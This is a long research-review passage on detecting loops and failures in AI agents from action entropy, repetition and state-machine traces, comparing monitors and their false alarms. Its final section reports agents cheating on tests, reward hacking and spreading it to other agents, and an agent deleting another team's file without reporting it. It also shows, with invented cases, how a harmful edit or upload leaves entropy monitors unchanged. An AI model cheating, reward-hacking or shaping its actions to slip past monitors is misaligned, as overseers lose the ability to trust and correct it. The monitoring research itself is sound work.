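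Both rules can flag legitimate repetition. Suppose an agent starts a long software build and checks on it every minute. Four replies of "still running" look the same as a loop, although waiting is the right thing to do. If the replies include the time elapsed, every observation is different, so neither rule detects a frozen build. The DeLoop rule also flags an agent that edits a file, reruns the tests and gets exactly the same failure, although the agent has learned that the edit did not work.

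A detector that ignores results raises even more false alarms. In the CodeGym runs with summaries, 29.9% of Qwen3-8B's repeated calls returned something new. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted three or more identical calls in a row, whatever they returned. It found this repetition in 12.4% of one model's samples and 28.9% of another's, and interpreted it as a sign that the agent was stuck. The same rule would also count an agent that repeats a call while waiting for a build.

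### Exact repeats and entropy on the same trace

Exact repeats and low action entropy can occur at different times. In this invented trace, a coding agent makes 20 calls, and a monitor computes action entropy over the latest eight:

| Calls | What the agent does | Exact repeats | Entropy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | searches, reads a file, edits another file and runs a test | 0 | too few calls |
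| 5–8 | does the same in another part of the project | 0 | 2 bits |
| 9–12 | makes calls 5–8 again and gets the same results | 4 | 2 bits |
| 13–16 | runs four new searches, each with new results | 0 | 1.55 bits |
| 17–20 | runs four more new searches, each with new results | 0 | 0 bits |

The DeLoop rule raises an alarm at call 9. Entropy stays at its maximum through call 13 because the agent is still using all four action types equally often. It first falls at call 14, when the agent has stopped repeating itself and started to find new information, and it reaches zero by call 20, even though the agent makes no more exact repeats. An alarm for low entropy would therefore miss the loop and go off during the search that followed.

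If the agent had instead rerun one test from call 9 onwards, both signals would have responded. The repeat detector would still have responded first because it needs only one match. Entropy falls gradually as old calls leave the window.

### Near-repeats on a screen

Agents that operate a computer through its screen rarely click on exactly the same pixel twice, so exact matching misses many of their loops. Lee and Choi (2026), in *CANDID*, use looser rules. Before each action, their software compares it with the last five and looks for three matches, counting the proposed action itself. These count as matches:

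- the same kind of action, such as a click, within 80 pixels of the same place
- another scroll or another wait
- exactly the same typed text or key press

Another rule applies when an agent produces the same response twice in a row and keeps taking the same kind of action. The software also checks a slightly longer stretch for repeated cycles of two to four actions, such as alternating clicks on two buttons.

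These rules also flag a lot of normal behaviour, such as scrolling through a long document, waiting for a download or pressing "Next" on three pages of a form. Lee and Choi therefore use the agent's own model to check whether the agent is stuck. They give it the task, the current screen and the recent actions, but not the rule that was triggered, because that might bias its answer. They do not report how often this check is right, and they note elsewhere that these small models often misjudge their own progress.

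A loop detector can help less when it intervenes too early. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B completed 32.8% of tasks within 50 steps without the detector and 34.8% with its standard settings. Requiring two matches instead of three reduced this to 33.0%, probably because the detector interrupted useful repetition. The 80-pixel allowance had no clear benefit. The agent completed 36.9% of tasks with an allowance of zero, though Lee and Choi caution that such differences may be chance. Their detector may also miss long or irregular cycles because it checks only the last few actions.

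Loose matching can reverse the signal. Chen and colleagues counted near-duplicate calls on CodeGym, where the agent used the same tool with different arguments and either got the same result or had changed the arguments only slightly. With full histories, these calls were more common in successful runs than in failed ones, apparently because trying small variations was a normal part of solving the tasks.

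### Pattern finders

Pattern finders look for repeated sequences, even when the calls aren't identical. One of them, Sequitur, reads a trace as a string of labels. Whenever a pair of neighbouring labels occurs a second time, it replaces both copies with a new symbol, which can then become part of a longer pattern. It reduces "search, read, edit, test, search, read, edit, test" to two copies of a single symbol that stands for the four-step round.

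Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, used Sequitur to monitor coding agents. Their tool raises an alarm when the same sequence of labels occurs three times in a row at the end of the trace. On the invented trace above, with its four labels, the alarm would go off at call 12. It would also go off if each round had repaired a different bug, because the labels do not show whether the work succeeded.

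Their other method, Matrix Profile, compares numbers instead of labels. It represents each step by features such as the length of the agent's reasoning, the tool and its arguments, the length of the result, the running time and whether there was an error. It then measures how similar stretches of the trace are, and Yang and colleagues raise an alarm when three consecutive stretches all resemble one another. This can catch an agent that keeps trying slightly different versions of a failed approach. It could also flag the eight productive searches at the end of the invented trace, since they are similar in most of these features.

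In a pilot study, the researchers ran these methods over 30 Python repair runs by the same model:

| Method | Loops reported in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| Sequitur on tool names | 3 |
| Sequitur on labels for each step's purpose and result | 1 |
| Matrix Profile | 36 |

They concluded that tool names alone cannot distinguish useful repetition from an unproductive loop. In the larger study that followed, a language model judged each alarm from the surrounding steps. It accepted 29 of 48 alarms from Sequitur and 1,134 of 1,841 from Matrix Profile, a precision of about 60% for both. The study did not measure how many loops either method missed.

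### Blocking, reminding and retraining

Chen and colleagues compared several remedies on CodeGym, all with Qwen3-8B and summarised histories:

| Remedy | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| refuse repeated calls | 5.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| remind the model when it is stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| choose actions more randomly | 63.3% | 29.3% | 17.0 |
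| train on the agent's own loops | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |

The figure for refusing repeated calls counts only the calls that ran. With the block in place, the model still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without it. An operator who counted only completed calls would think the problem was solved, so a log should also record refused calls. In *Feedback That Backfires*, a ban that prevented the model from writing a repeated call stopped the loop, but the model did not solve the task either. In 18% of its actions, it wrote prose where the harness expected a tool call, which a ban on repeats cannot fix.

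Making the agent's choices more random increased both loops and success, so a remedy can help an agent without making it less repetitive. In the same experiment, ending the run as soon as the agent seemed stuck reduced success to 21.7%.

Reminders work better on some models than on others. When Lee and Choi told a 30-billion-parameter screen agent that it was looping and asked it to change course, it repeated the exact action 61.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues had more success with three models on software repairs, where the agent made a meaningful correction in 67.8% of cases after a short reminder. But these corrections did not often lead to the right repair. The agent fixed 105 of 270 bugs with short reminders, compared with 101 without help.

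Once the model has confirmed a loop, *CANDID* samples four possible actions, removes those that match the loop and has the agent choose from the rest. Qwen3-VL-8B gained about two percentage points from this method alone. The larger gains that Lee and Choi report for other models came partly or wholly from a separate check on whether the agent had finished its task.

The DeLoop method changes the model itself. It searches the agent's past runs for loops and pairs each one with the first later action that was neither a loop nor the same call. In the server example, the repeated search is the rejected action and marking the server is the preferred one. Direct preference optimisation trains the model on these pairs. Nobody has to label the runs as successes or failures, and 82.6% of the pairs came from runs that failed.

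After training on 8,000 pairs, Qwen3-8B looped in 6.1% of runs and solved about as many tasks in less than a third of the steps. Having fewer steps in which to loop does not explain the whole improvement, since the share of steps 6 to 10 that were loops also fell, from 22.3% to 4.1%. The model's repeated calls were more often useful, with 69.8% returning something new after training, up from 29.9%. An alarm that counted all repeats would therefore be wrong more often for the trained model.

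Part of the change came from the agent finishing sooner. At points where it had previously looped, the share of next actions that submitted a final answer rose from 3.6% to 24.0%. With a higher learning rate, the loop rate fell to 0.7%, but the agent took only 1.6 steps per task and solved 19.3% of tasks. An agent can avoid loops by giving up early, so operators should also check task success when the loop rate falls.

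## How well does action diversity predict failure?

Cho and colleagues tested predictors of failure on the nine of their twelve collections of traces that had usable outcomes. The predictors did well on complete runs, but action entropy, a measure of diversity across all of an agent's actions, accounted for only part of that performance. The same change in entropy was a sign of failure on some tasks and of success on others.

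### Turning traces into a state machine

Cho and colleagues summarise each collection as a finite-state machine, which is a map of the states an agent can be in and the moves between them. They start with traces in which a short label replaces each message, then take three steps:

1. They put all the traces into one tree, where two runs share a branch for as long as their labels match.
2. They merge all the points in the tree that follow the same label. The map then has one state per label, plus a starting state.
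3. They drop any move that occurred only once in the whole collection, unless it is the only way out of its state.

In the trace "user, search, edit, search, execute", the two searches become one state, so the map has a cycle from search to edit and back. The map for the coding agent SWE-agent has 25 states, and the largest map, for telecom customer service, has 43.

Almost every trace fits its map, whether or not the run succeeded, so the fit alone predicts failure no better than chance. The frequency of each move is more informative. The probability that label a follows state q is estimated as

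P(a | q) = (C(q, a) + 1) / (N(q) + K)

where C(q, a) is how often a followed q in the training runs, N(q) is the total number of moves out of q, and K is the number of labels. Adding 1 prevents a move that never occurred in training from getting a probability of zero. The surprise of a step is −log₂ P, and the surprise of a trace is the average over its steps. Suppose there are four labels and agents left the "edit" state 96 times, 71 times to test and 3 times to edit again. A test after an edit then has a probability of 72/100 and a surprise of 0.47 bits, while a second edit has a probability of 4/100 and a surprise of 4.64 bits.

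Surprise and diversity measure different things. An agent that strictly alternates between two actions has a transition entropy of zero, but its surprise is high if other runs rarely made those moves.

The main predictor combines five measures of surprise with facts about each state, such as how often the agent visited it, how long its messages were and how often errors occurred there. A standard machine-learning classifier then learns which combinations are associated with failure.

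### How much of the prediction comes from variety

Cho and colleagues also trained a simpler classifier on two numbers, trace length and action entropy. The table compares the AUROC of this classifier and the main predictor on complete runs. It leaves out the ninth collection, which has safety labels.

| Collection | Task | Length and entropy | Main predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench telecom | customer service | 0.725 | 0.941 |
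| WebArena | websites | 0.718 | 0.903 |
| AgentNet | desktop programs | 0.724 | 0.890 |
| tau2-bench airline | customer service | 0.625 | 0.864 |
| SWE-agent | software repair | 0.690 | 0.799 |
| tau2-bench retail | customer service | 0.596 | 0.779 |
| OSWorld | desktop programs | 0.770 | 0.774 |
| SWE-smith | software repair | 0.695 | 0.703 |

A simpler predictor that uses length and entropy beats chance everywhere, but usually not by much. The main predictor does much better than this in customer service, but about the same on OSWorld and SWE-smith. Some of the difference may come from the classifiers, since the simpler predictor used logistic regression and the main one used decision trees.

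On SWE-agent, length alone scored 0.659, so entropy seems to add about three points, although the two figures come from separate experiments. State-machine features scored 0.790 without length, and adding length did not improve the score. Cho and colleagues conclude that the signal is structural and not a stand-in for length. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because entropy and several other features correlate strongly with length, so a classifier can recover much of the length from them.

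The state machine adds little to simpler summaries of the labels. On SWE-agent, a few statistics, including entropy, length and the share of repeated states, scored 0.782. All the label information together scored 0.793, and the state features scored 0.813. On SWE-smith, label frequencies alone scored 0.708, and the state features scored 0.718. These small gains may not come from the state machine, because the state features include message lengths and error rates, which the label sequences lack.

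Transition entropy, the uncertainty about the next label given the previous three, looks even less useful on its own. It differed by at most 0.07 bits between successful and failed runs.

### The direction changes between tasks

Cho and colleagues count a loop whenever an agent returns to a state it has already visited. A second search counts, even with a new query, so this definition is much looser than the exact repeats that DeLoop linked to failure. The table shows the average number of loops per run, along with action entropy early and late in the run:

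| Collection | Loops, successful runs | Loops, failed runs | Ratio | Early entropy | Late entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 25.3 | 54.8 | 2.17 | 1.83 | 1.69 |
| SWE-smith | 43.6 | 60.7 | 1.39 | 2.17 | 1.72 |
| tau2-bench airline | 17.1 | 21.5 | 1.26 | 2.17 | 1.95 |
| tau2-bench retail | 20.3 | 21.0 | 1.03 | 2.32 | 2.03 |
| tau2-bench telecom | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 0.97 |
| AgentNet | 28.1 | 21.0 | 0.75 | 2.10 | 2.28 |
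| WebArena | 9.9 | 6.4 | 0.65 | 1.42 | 1.60 |

Failed SWE-agent runs looped more than twice as much as successful ones, while failed WebArena runs looped 0.65 times as much. As a predictor of failure, loop count had an AUROC of 0.665 on SWE-agent and 0.289 on WebArena. More loops therefore predicted success on WebArena, with an AUROC of 0.711, so loop count was at least as informative there as on SWE-agent. Cho and colleagues interpret the WebArena loops as productive exploration of complicated websites.

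Much of this signal probably reflects run length. Failed SWE-agent runs were 29 steps longer on average and had 29.5 more loops. On SWE-smith, they were 18 steps longer and had 17.1 more loops. Once an agent has visited its usual states, almost every further step returns to one of them, so longer runs have more loops. If this explanation also holds for WebArena, failed runs there should have been shorter than successful ones, perhaps because the agent gave up. That seems to conflict with a statement elsewhere in the paper that failed runs were longer in all the collections.

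The change in entropy over a run also varies by task. Entropy fell from the early to the late phase in the coding and customer-service collections and rose in AgentNet and WebArena. The paper's caption defines this drift as early minus late entropy, but its figures are late minus early, so a negative value means that the agent's actions became less varied. In all seven collections, entropy was lowest in the middle phase, so an alarm triggered by a drop from the beginning to the middle of a run would often go off during normal work.

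These averages include both successful and failed runs, so they do not show whether a fall in entropy predicts failure. The paper lists an AUROC next to each drift figure but does not name the feature used to calculate it. The listed values go as low as 0.349, while the text gives a range of 0.611 to 0.731 for prediction from separate phases. Neither set of figures can show whether falling or rising entropy predicts failure.

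The weights in another of the study's classifiers linked success on SWE-agent to high entropy in the first half of a run and to visiting more states. On SWE-smith, high entropy in the second half was linked to failure. Both collections consist of software repairs, and the two results are compatible if good runs explore early and vary their actions less later. Even so, averaging entropy over the whole run would mislead an operator.

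### Failed runs that look orderly

Cho and colleagues sorted SWE-agent's failed runs into two groups. The first group, 44% of the failures, averaged 99 steps per run. About 92% of those steps returned to an earlier state, and half the runs ended in the middle of editing. The other 56% averaged 29 steps, and nearly all of them submitted an incorrect repair. Low action diversity is a plausible warning sign for the long, stuck runs, but the short ones look much like ordinary successful runs.

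Failed runs can also look more chaotic than they are when they outnumber successful ones. SWE-agent had five times as many failed runs as successful ones. A map built only from the failures had 25 states and 60 moves, compared with 9 states and 16 moves for the successes, and the failures followed 5.4 times as many distinct paths. The difference per run was much smaller, at 0.90 distinct paths for failures and 0.82 for successes.

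### Does the signal come early enough?

The study's runtime monitor flags a run when the agent returns to earlier states too often, subject to a condition on how many different states it has visited. On SWE-agent, it raised its alarms 32% of the way through a run on average, with 85.9% precision, 95.5% recall and an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 0.904.

But 84.3% of the runs failed, so flagging every run would score 0.914. Out of 1,000 such runs, the monitor would catch about 805 of the 843 failures and also flag about 132 of the 157 successes, or 84%. Using it to stop runs early would save a lot of computation but also end most of the runs that were going to succeed.

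A stricter threshold, which required more than 95.7% of steps to return to an earlier state, eliminated false alarms in the test set. However, the monitor then caught only 11.3% of failures, on average 59% of the way through the run. That set had only about 63 successful runs, so the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5%.

Results on other tasks were mixed. Flagged airline runs failed 1.27 times as often as airline runs overall, and the alarm came 56% of the way through the run on average. In retail, flagged runs failed slightly less often than average.

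AUROC avoids the problem with F1, because flagging every run scores 0.5. State features from the first 25% of each SWE-agent run gave an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.77 for the whole run in the same experiment. Even 0.66 overstates how well a live monitor would do, because the 25% point can't be identified until the run ends. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, rebuilt the predictor and nearly matched its published result on complete runs, with 0.806 against 0.799. Their version scored 0.630 at the 25% mark, but only 0.566 when they cut every run after a fixed number of turns, with a similar amount of the run visible. The final length of the run scored 0.614 on its own, so cutting by percentage had leaked information about that length.

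Cho and colleagues also classify 97% of SWE-agent's failures as sudden, with no gradual decline beforehand, yet report that successful and failed runs start to differ after 8.7% of their length. Both findings can be true because they rest on different measures. "Sudden" describes how well a run fits the map, and since nearly all runs fit almost perfectly, a gradual decline had little chance to show. The 8.7% figure compares the mix of states across all successful runs with the mix across all failed runs, and these can differ on average long before anyone can tell which individual run will fail.

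The early difference is also small. At the state where the next moves of successful and failed runs differed most, Cho and colleagues found a Jensen-Shannon divergence of only 0.014, where zero means identical distributions. From eight states associated with failure, agents returned to a successful path within two steps 95.7% of the time, so an alarm at the first sign of trouble would often interrupt an agent that was about to recover.

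### Hard tasks or failing runs?

A predictor can score well by identifying hard tasks, even if it can't distinguish failing runs from successful runs of the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the example of an agent that attempted two software repairs ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A score that assigns a failure risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the easier repair and 0.9 to every attempt at the harder one has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within each task, however, the AUROC is 0.5 because all ten attempts get the same score.

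In the collections studied, more than 99.9% of the pairs of runs compared in an ordinary AUROC involve different tasks or different models. For 80,036 SWE-agent runs, a score based only on how often the same model failed its other attempts at the same task reached an AUROC of 0.945, higher than the best result in the automata study.

They then trained predictors on the first few turns of each run, using features that included repetition and the diversity of tools as well as message length and text:

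| Turns observed | AUROC over all runs | AUROC within the same task and model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Early in a run, most of the apparent warning of failure came from differences between tasks and models, and information about the run itself built up later. After one turn, the rebuilt automata predictor scored 0.507 within tasks, which is close to chance.

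Action diversity predicted failure less well for stronger models. For the coding model Qwen3-Coder-480B, the within-task score stayed at chance through 20 turns. Across 17 models on a mixed set of tasks, the score fell as capability rose (correlation −0.66), from 0.83 for the weakest model to 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The models differ in more than capability, so this pattern could have other causes, but it suggests that results from older agents overstate how well a monitor would detect failures in current ones.

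Whether a signal indicates failure or success can also depend on which runs are compared. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite work by Mehtiyev and Assunção on 9,374 coding runs. Failed runs were longer than successful runs by the same agent, but when different agents attempted the same task, the failed runs were often shorter. This may be because more capable agents investigate for longer. Entropy and loop counts closely follow run length, so they could reverse in the same way.

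Recognising hard tasks is still useful for deciding where to direct computing time or human attention. Stopping a particular run early requires much more accurate prediction of which runs of the same task will fail. In simulations with recorded runs, early stopping increased the number of tasks solved on a fixed budget only when the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Predictors based on the first few turns reached 0.50 to 0.55.

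### Robots that freeze, drift or grasp nothing

Robots provide the clearest case of diversity moving in both directions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tri-Info*, studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. These actions are continuous movements, so there are no types to count. The researchers instead compress the model's internal representation of each action and estimate entropy from how widely the recent actions spread. They combine three signals:

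- action entropy
- the mutual information between consecutive actions, which is how far one action predicts the next
- the mutual information between actions and state changes, which is how far the change in the robot's surroundings reveals what it did

They examined 20 runs of each of three kinds of failure. In a freeze, the robot stalls and action entropy falls. In a drift, it abandons its goal and moves erratically, and entropy rises. In a phantom grasp, it continues as if it were holding an object it never picked up. Its movements can be as varied as before, but they no longer move the object, so the link between actions and state changes weakens. In all three kinds of failure, consecutive actions became worse predictors of each other.

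These patterns make sense physically, but the evidence for them is partly circular because the researchers lined up the runs by when their detector raised its alarm, and the detector responds to changes in these same signals.

Action entropy was also one of the best single predictors. Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Chance is 0.5. With a simple classifier that used one moment at a time, entropy averaged 0.75 across nine combinations of model and task, the highest of eight candidate signals. Scores varied widely, however. On the CALVIN benchmark, entropy scored 0.92 for one model and 0.55 for two others. A simple classifier can treat either high or low entropy as a sign of failure, but not both, which may explain some of the poor results. A small neural network that used entropy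 over time raised the average to 0.77 and the two weak scores to 0.76 and 0.85.

Entropy alone became much less reliable when the detector moved to a robot or model it had not trained on:

| Signals | Same setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| action entropy | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| consecutive actions | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| actions and state changes | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| all three | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| all eight candidates | 0.87 | 0.74 |

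Adding the other two signals to entropy raised the score by only 0.01 in the familiar setting, but by 0.27 in the new settings. A developer who tested only on one robot would therefore have seen little reason to include them. In separate tests, the full detector scored 0.90 on a new model, 0.70 in a new environment, and 0.82 when it moved from one model in simulation to another on a real robot.

The combination may also be useful for software agents. When an agent keeps editing a file the program never loads, the failure resembles a phantom grasp, because the agent's actions vary but the test results do not change. None of these studies tested this comparison.

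### Tool entropy in finished runs

The most direct evidence that low tool entropy is a sign of failure comes from *Tool-Entropy Collapse* (Vicentino, 2026), a small study of 99 runs of Qwen3.6-27B on software tasks. In 20 of them, about a third of the failures, the model's internal activations indicated success, but the agent never called the tool that ends the task. In these runs, which Vicentino calls "wandering", the agent kept testing and viewing files, and the median tool entropy was 0.41 times that of the 40 successful runs.

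According to Vicentino's forum post on the study, an alarm for low tool entropy caught 11 of the 20 wandering runs (55%) and falsely flagged 2 of the 40 successful runs (5%). With so few runs, one or two different outcomes would change these rates noticeably. Vicentino also developed and scored the alarm on the same runs, after they had finished, so the results don't show whether it could detect a failure early. The alarm did not cover the other two thirds of the failures.

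Larger public collections show a gap in the same direction. The ratio was again 0.41 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and 0.71 for GPT-5. Bias from short traces is unlikely to explain the gap, because wandering agents do not stop by themselves. Their traces are probably longer, which would make them look more varied.

The signal disappeared on MALT, a collection of agent runs from the evaluator METR across more than 15 task families. Tool entropy was 1.459 in runs where the agent gave up and 1.449 in successful ones. Giving up may be a different kind of failure from wandering, and agents in MALT could take fewer kinds of action. Vicentino limits the claim to long coding tasks with a wide choice of tools.

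Tool entropy has the advantage of being easy to compute, since it needs only the log. *No Better Than Behavioral* (2026), a follow-up on the same 99 runs, tested whether changes inside the model could detect wandering better or earlier. These changes did no better than tool entropy.

Tool entropy often falls during customer service tasks. *Tool Distribution Drift in 1,960 Tau-Bench Agent Trajectories*, an analysis by the monitoring project Aegis, compared the first four and last four tool calls in each of the only 812 runs that had at least eight. Entropy fell by at least 0.3 nats in 39.8% of them. In retail tasks, this happened in 48.2% of runs by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 28.1% of runs by OpenAI's GPT-4o, both now old models.

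Aegis did not compare these falls in action diversity with task success, and it points out that a narrower range of actions is often correct in this work. Once the agent has found the customer and the order, only a few tools are still relevant.

The small windows also limit entropy to five possible values, since four calls can give only 0, 0.56, 0.69, 1.04 or 1.39 nats. If the first four calls all use different tools and the last four include one repeat, entropy falls by 0.35 nats, which is enough to count as a collapse. Aegis found that runs either stayed level or dropped by about 0.4 nats, with few in between, and interpreted this as agents falling "off a cliff". But four-call windows cannot produce a fall between 0.13 and 0.35 nats, so the gap is at least partly an artefact of the window size.

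### Confident and wrong

Policy entropy is no more reliable a predictor of failure. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models with several harnesses on mathematics, science and other questions, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Some of the longest wrong attempts had low average token entropy, so the models remained confident while working towards a wrong answer. Entropy also often fell after a tool returned a result, whether the final answer was right or wrong.

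In the same study, a single run distorted an average. For one combination of model and harness, tool use made up 61.0% of all steps in the wrong attempts, but all of that tool use came from one of 75 runs. When Zhou and colleagues instead calculated the share for each run and averaged those shares, the result was 1.3%.

Some behavioural patterns can signal failure before a run ends. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), one language model monitored another as it searched the web and judged its risk of failure from patterns such as repeated unsuccessful searches. Halfway through the run, the monitor's judgments had an AUROC of 0.680, compared with 0.560 for the agent's stated confidence. By the end, the agent's confidence was the better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.933 compared with 0.806 for the monitor. The monitor could read the search results, so its early advantage does not show that counting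 actions would have been enough to predict failure.

### Disagreement between repeated runs

When an agent runs the same task several times, more variety tends to go with more errors. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave 200 questions to four models ten times each, for 8,000 runs. The agent could search, retrieve a text or give its final answer. Mehta counted how many different sequences of actions each model used per question:

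| Model | Accuracy with at most 2 sequences | Accuracy with at least 4 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% |

Question difficulty explains much of the gap, since hard questions lead to both more varied searches and more errors. After adjusting for the four models' average accuracy on each question, Mehta still found a correlation of −0.49 between variety and accuracy for Gemini, but only −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama and almost none for Claude.

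The best consistency measure for each model detected failures with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.78. That measure was the number of action sequences for Gemini and the entropy of the final answers for the other three models. For those three, variation in the final answers therefore predicted failure better than variation in the actions.

The method can miss errors that an agent makes consistently. On 5.5% to 10% of questions, a model took at most two routes and its most common answer was wrong. These cases made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's. As agents become more consistent, the method may therefore miss a larger share of their mistakes.

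Repeated runs also produce only one score per question. An operator can use that score to decide which questions to send to a person, but not to tell which of the ten attempts went wrong. For three of the models, answering only when three runs agreed gave an accuracy of 87% to 88% but left 38% to 46% of questions unanswered. For Gemini, the same rule raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%.

### Which change signals failure on which task

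The direction depends on both the task and the kind of failure, and most of the evidence comes from finished runs:

| Task and failure | Change associated with failure | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| software repair, agent stuck | lower tool entropy, more returns to earlier actions | loop counts largely follow run length |
| software repair, wrong solution submitted | no clear change | the runs resemble short successful ones |
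| websites and desktop programs | fewer returns to earlier actions in two collections | failed runs may simply have ended sooner |
| customer service | no consistent change in loops, and narrowing is often normal | the study of narrowing did not check outcomes |
| robot freezes | lower action entropy | 20 runs, aligned at the detector's own alarm |
| robot drifts | higher action entropy | 20 runs, aligned at the detector's own alarm |
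| robot grasps nothing | weaker link between actions and state changes | 20 runs, aligned at the detector's own alarm |
| same question answered repeatedly | more distinct routes and answers | difficulty explains much of the gap |

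## Can a change in diversity reveal misalignment?

A misaligned agent may complete its task, so a detector of failed runs can miss it. Most of the predictors in the previous section learned from whether a run passed its task's check, which an agent can do by cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 traces. When the prompt did not mention cheating, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. A detector trained on pass or fail would learn to classify those runs as healthy.

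Most of the evidence on diversity and misalignment concerns reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the intended work. Reward hacking is easier to count than other kinds of misalignment.

### Why misalignment might show up

If an exploit earns reward during training, it becomes more likely, like any other rewarded behaviour. Suppose honest repairs use search, read, edit and test equally often, while the exploit takes one search and one read. As the exploit replaces honest repairs, the average action entropy per run falls from 2 bits to 1, and repeated runs become more alike. But a legitimate shortcut would have the same effect, so a developer who sees a fall still has to find out which of the two the model has learned.

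Agents can also exploit the same weakness through different actions. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes agents that obtained the reference code for software tasks during training instead of writing their own. Some looked in the project's version history, while others used a download command, a package installer or Python's networking functions. Programmers use all of these tools for ordinary work. In response, the researchers disabled version-history commands and blocked most network access, which would change the mix of actions in honest runs too.

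An agent trying to get around an obstacle might narrow its tool use by retrying one blocked route, or widen it by turning to tools it had no reason to use before. In Kouremetis's study, the obstacle was a prompt, the strictest version of which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Under that version, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, and the cheating that remained shifted from web searches towards probing the test's own infrastructure. An operator who had learned to recognise cheating from the mix of actions under one prompt could therefore have missed it under the other.

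Many copies of an agent might give a clearer signal than a single run. If hundreds of copies with unrelated tasks start taking the same unusual actions, variety across the fleet drops, even if each run looks normal. Misconduct can spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

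Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading, since 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat. Cheating also carried over to new problems. On a problem with no earlier submissions to copy, 70% of agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

These are rates of cheating, not measurements of diversity, so it is unclear how visible the spread would be in the action logs. Copies can also start to act alike for harmless reasons. They may adopt a teammate's good solution, or an engineer may give all of them a new tool on the same day.

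### Why misalignment might not show up

A capable agent can pursue the wrong aim with an ordinary mix of actions. In this invented example, a coding agent makes 50 calls:

| Run | Reads | Searches | Edits | Tests | Uploads | Action entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary repair | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1.922 bits |
| one edit is harmful | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1.922 bits |
| a harmful upload replaces one edit | 20 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 2.016 bits |
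| harmless documentation task | 35 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.157 bits |

In the second run, the agent replaces an edit that fixed a bug with one that copies customer records into a public file. The log still contains ten edits in the same positions, so neither action entropy nor transition entropy changes.

In the third run, the harmful call is an upload, a type the agent had not used before. Entropy rises by 0.094 bits, which could easily be chance. If the agent chose every call independently with the probabilities of the ordinary run, entropy would vary between runs of this length with a standard deviation of about 0.08 bits. Replacing one call in a 50-call trace cannot change action entropy by more than 0.14 bits.

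The harmless documentation task lowers entropy by 0.765 bits, about eight times as much as the upload raises it. An alarm sensitive enough to detect the upload would therefore go off whenever users asked for a different kind of work.

Repeating the harmful action doesn't necessarily make it detectable through entropy either. If the agent replaced all ten edits with uploads, its action entropy would still be 1.922 bits, because entropy depends on how often each type of action occurs, not what it is. For the same reason, a more detailed label for the harmful edit would only add one more rare type to the count, and entropy still wouldn't measure harm.

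*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a similar case from a test by the security company Gray Swan. An agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Deleting files was part of the job, so the log would show this as one deletion among others. To detect the harm, a monitor would need data on who was using the file.

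A monitored statistic can also stay normal when the underlying behaviour does not. Diversity is even less informative if developers train a model to increase it. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) warns that a model rewarded for variety may neglect correct reasoning, because variety is the easier of the two to achieve on hard problems. Its method therefore rewards variety only in correct solutions.

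### Entropy during reward hacking

A direct test has to measure entropy and reward hacking in the same models. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pessimism's Paradox* with three versions of Qwen3-14B. They trained the versions with direct preference optimisation, using a weak, medium or strong penalty for moving away from the original model. They then trained all three on school mathematics problems with an imperfect reward, the average score from three small models trained to predict preferences. They also checked the answers separately to compare this reward with real accuracy.

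Their measure of damage adds up how far the reward exceeded accuracy during training. It was 31.1 with the weak penalty, 43.0 with the medium one and 145.8 with the strong one.

Policy entropy barely reflected this difference. Before the second stage of training, it was between 0.81 and 0.82 in all three versions. Afterwards it had fallen by about 0.004 in the version with the least damage and risen by about 0.0025 in the version with the most. Changes this small might not have triggered an alarm for falling entropy, but if they had, it would have flagged the version with the least damage. Template collapse is another case in which entropy stays high while training goes wrong.

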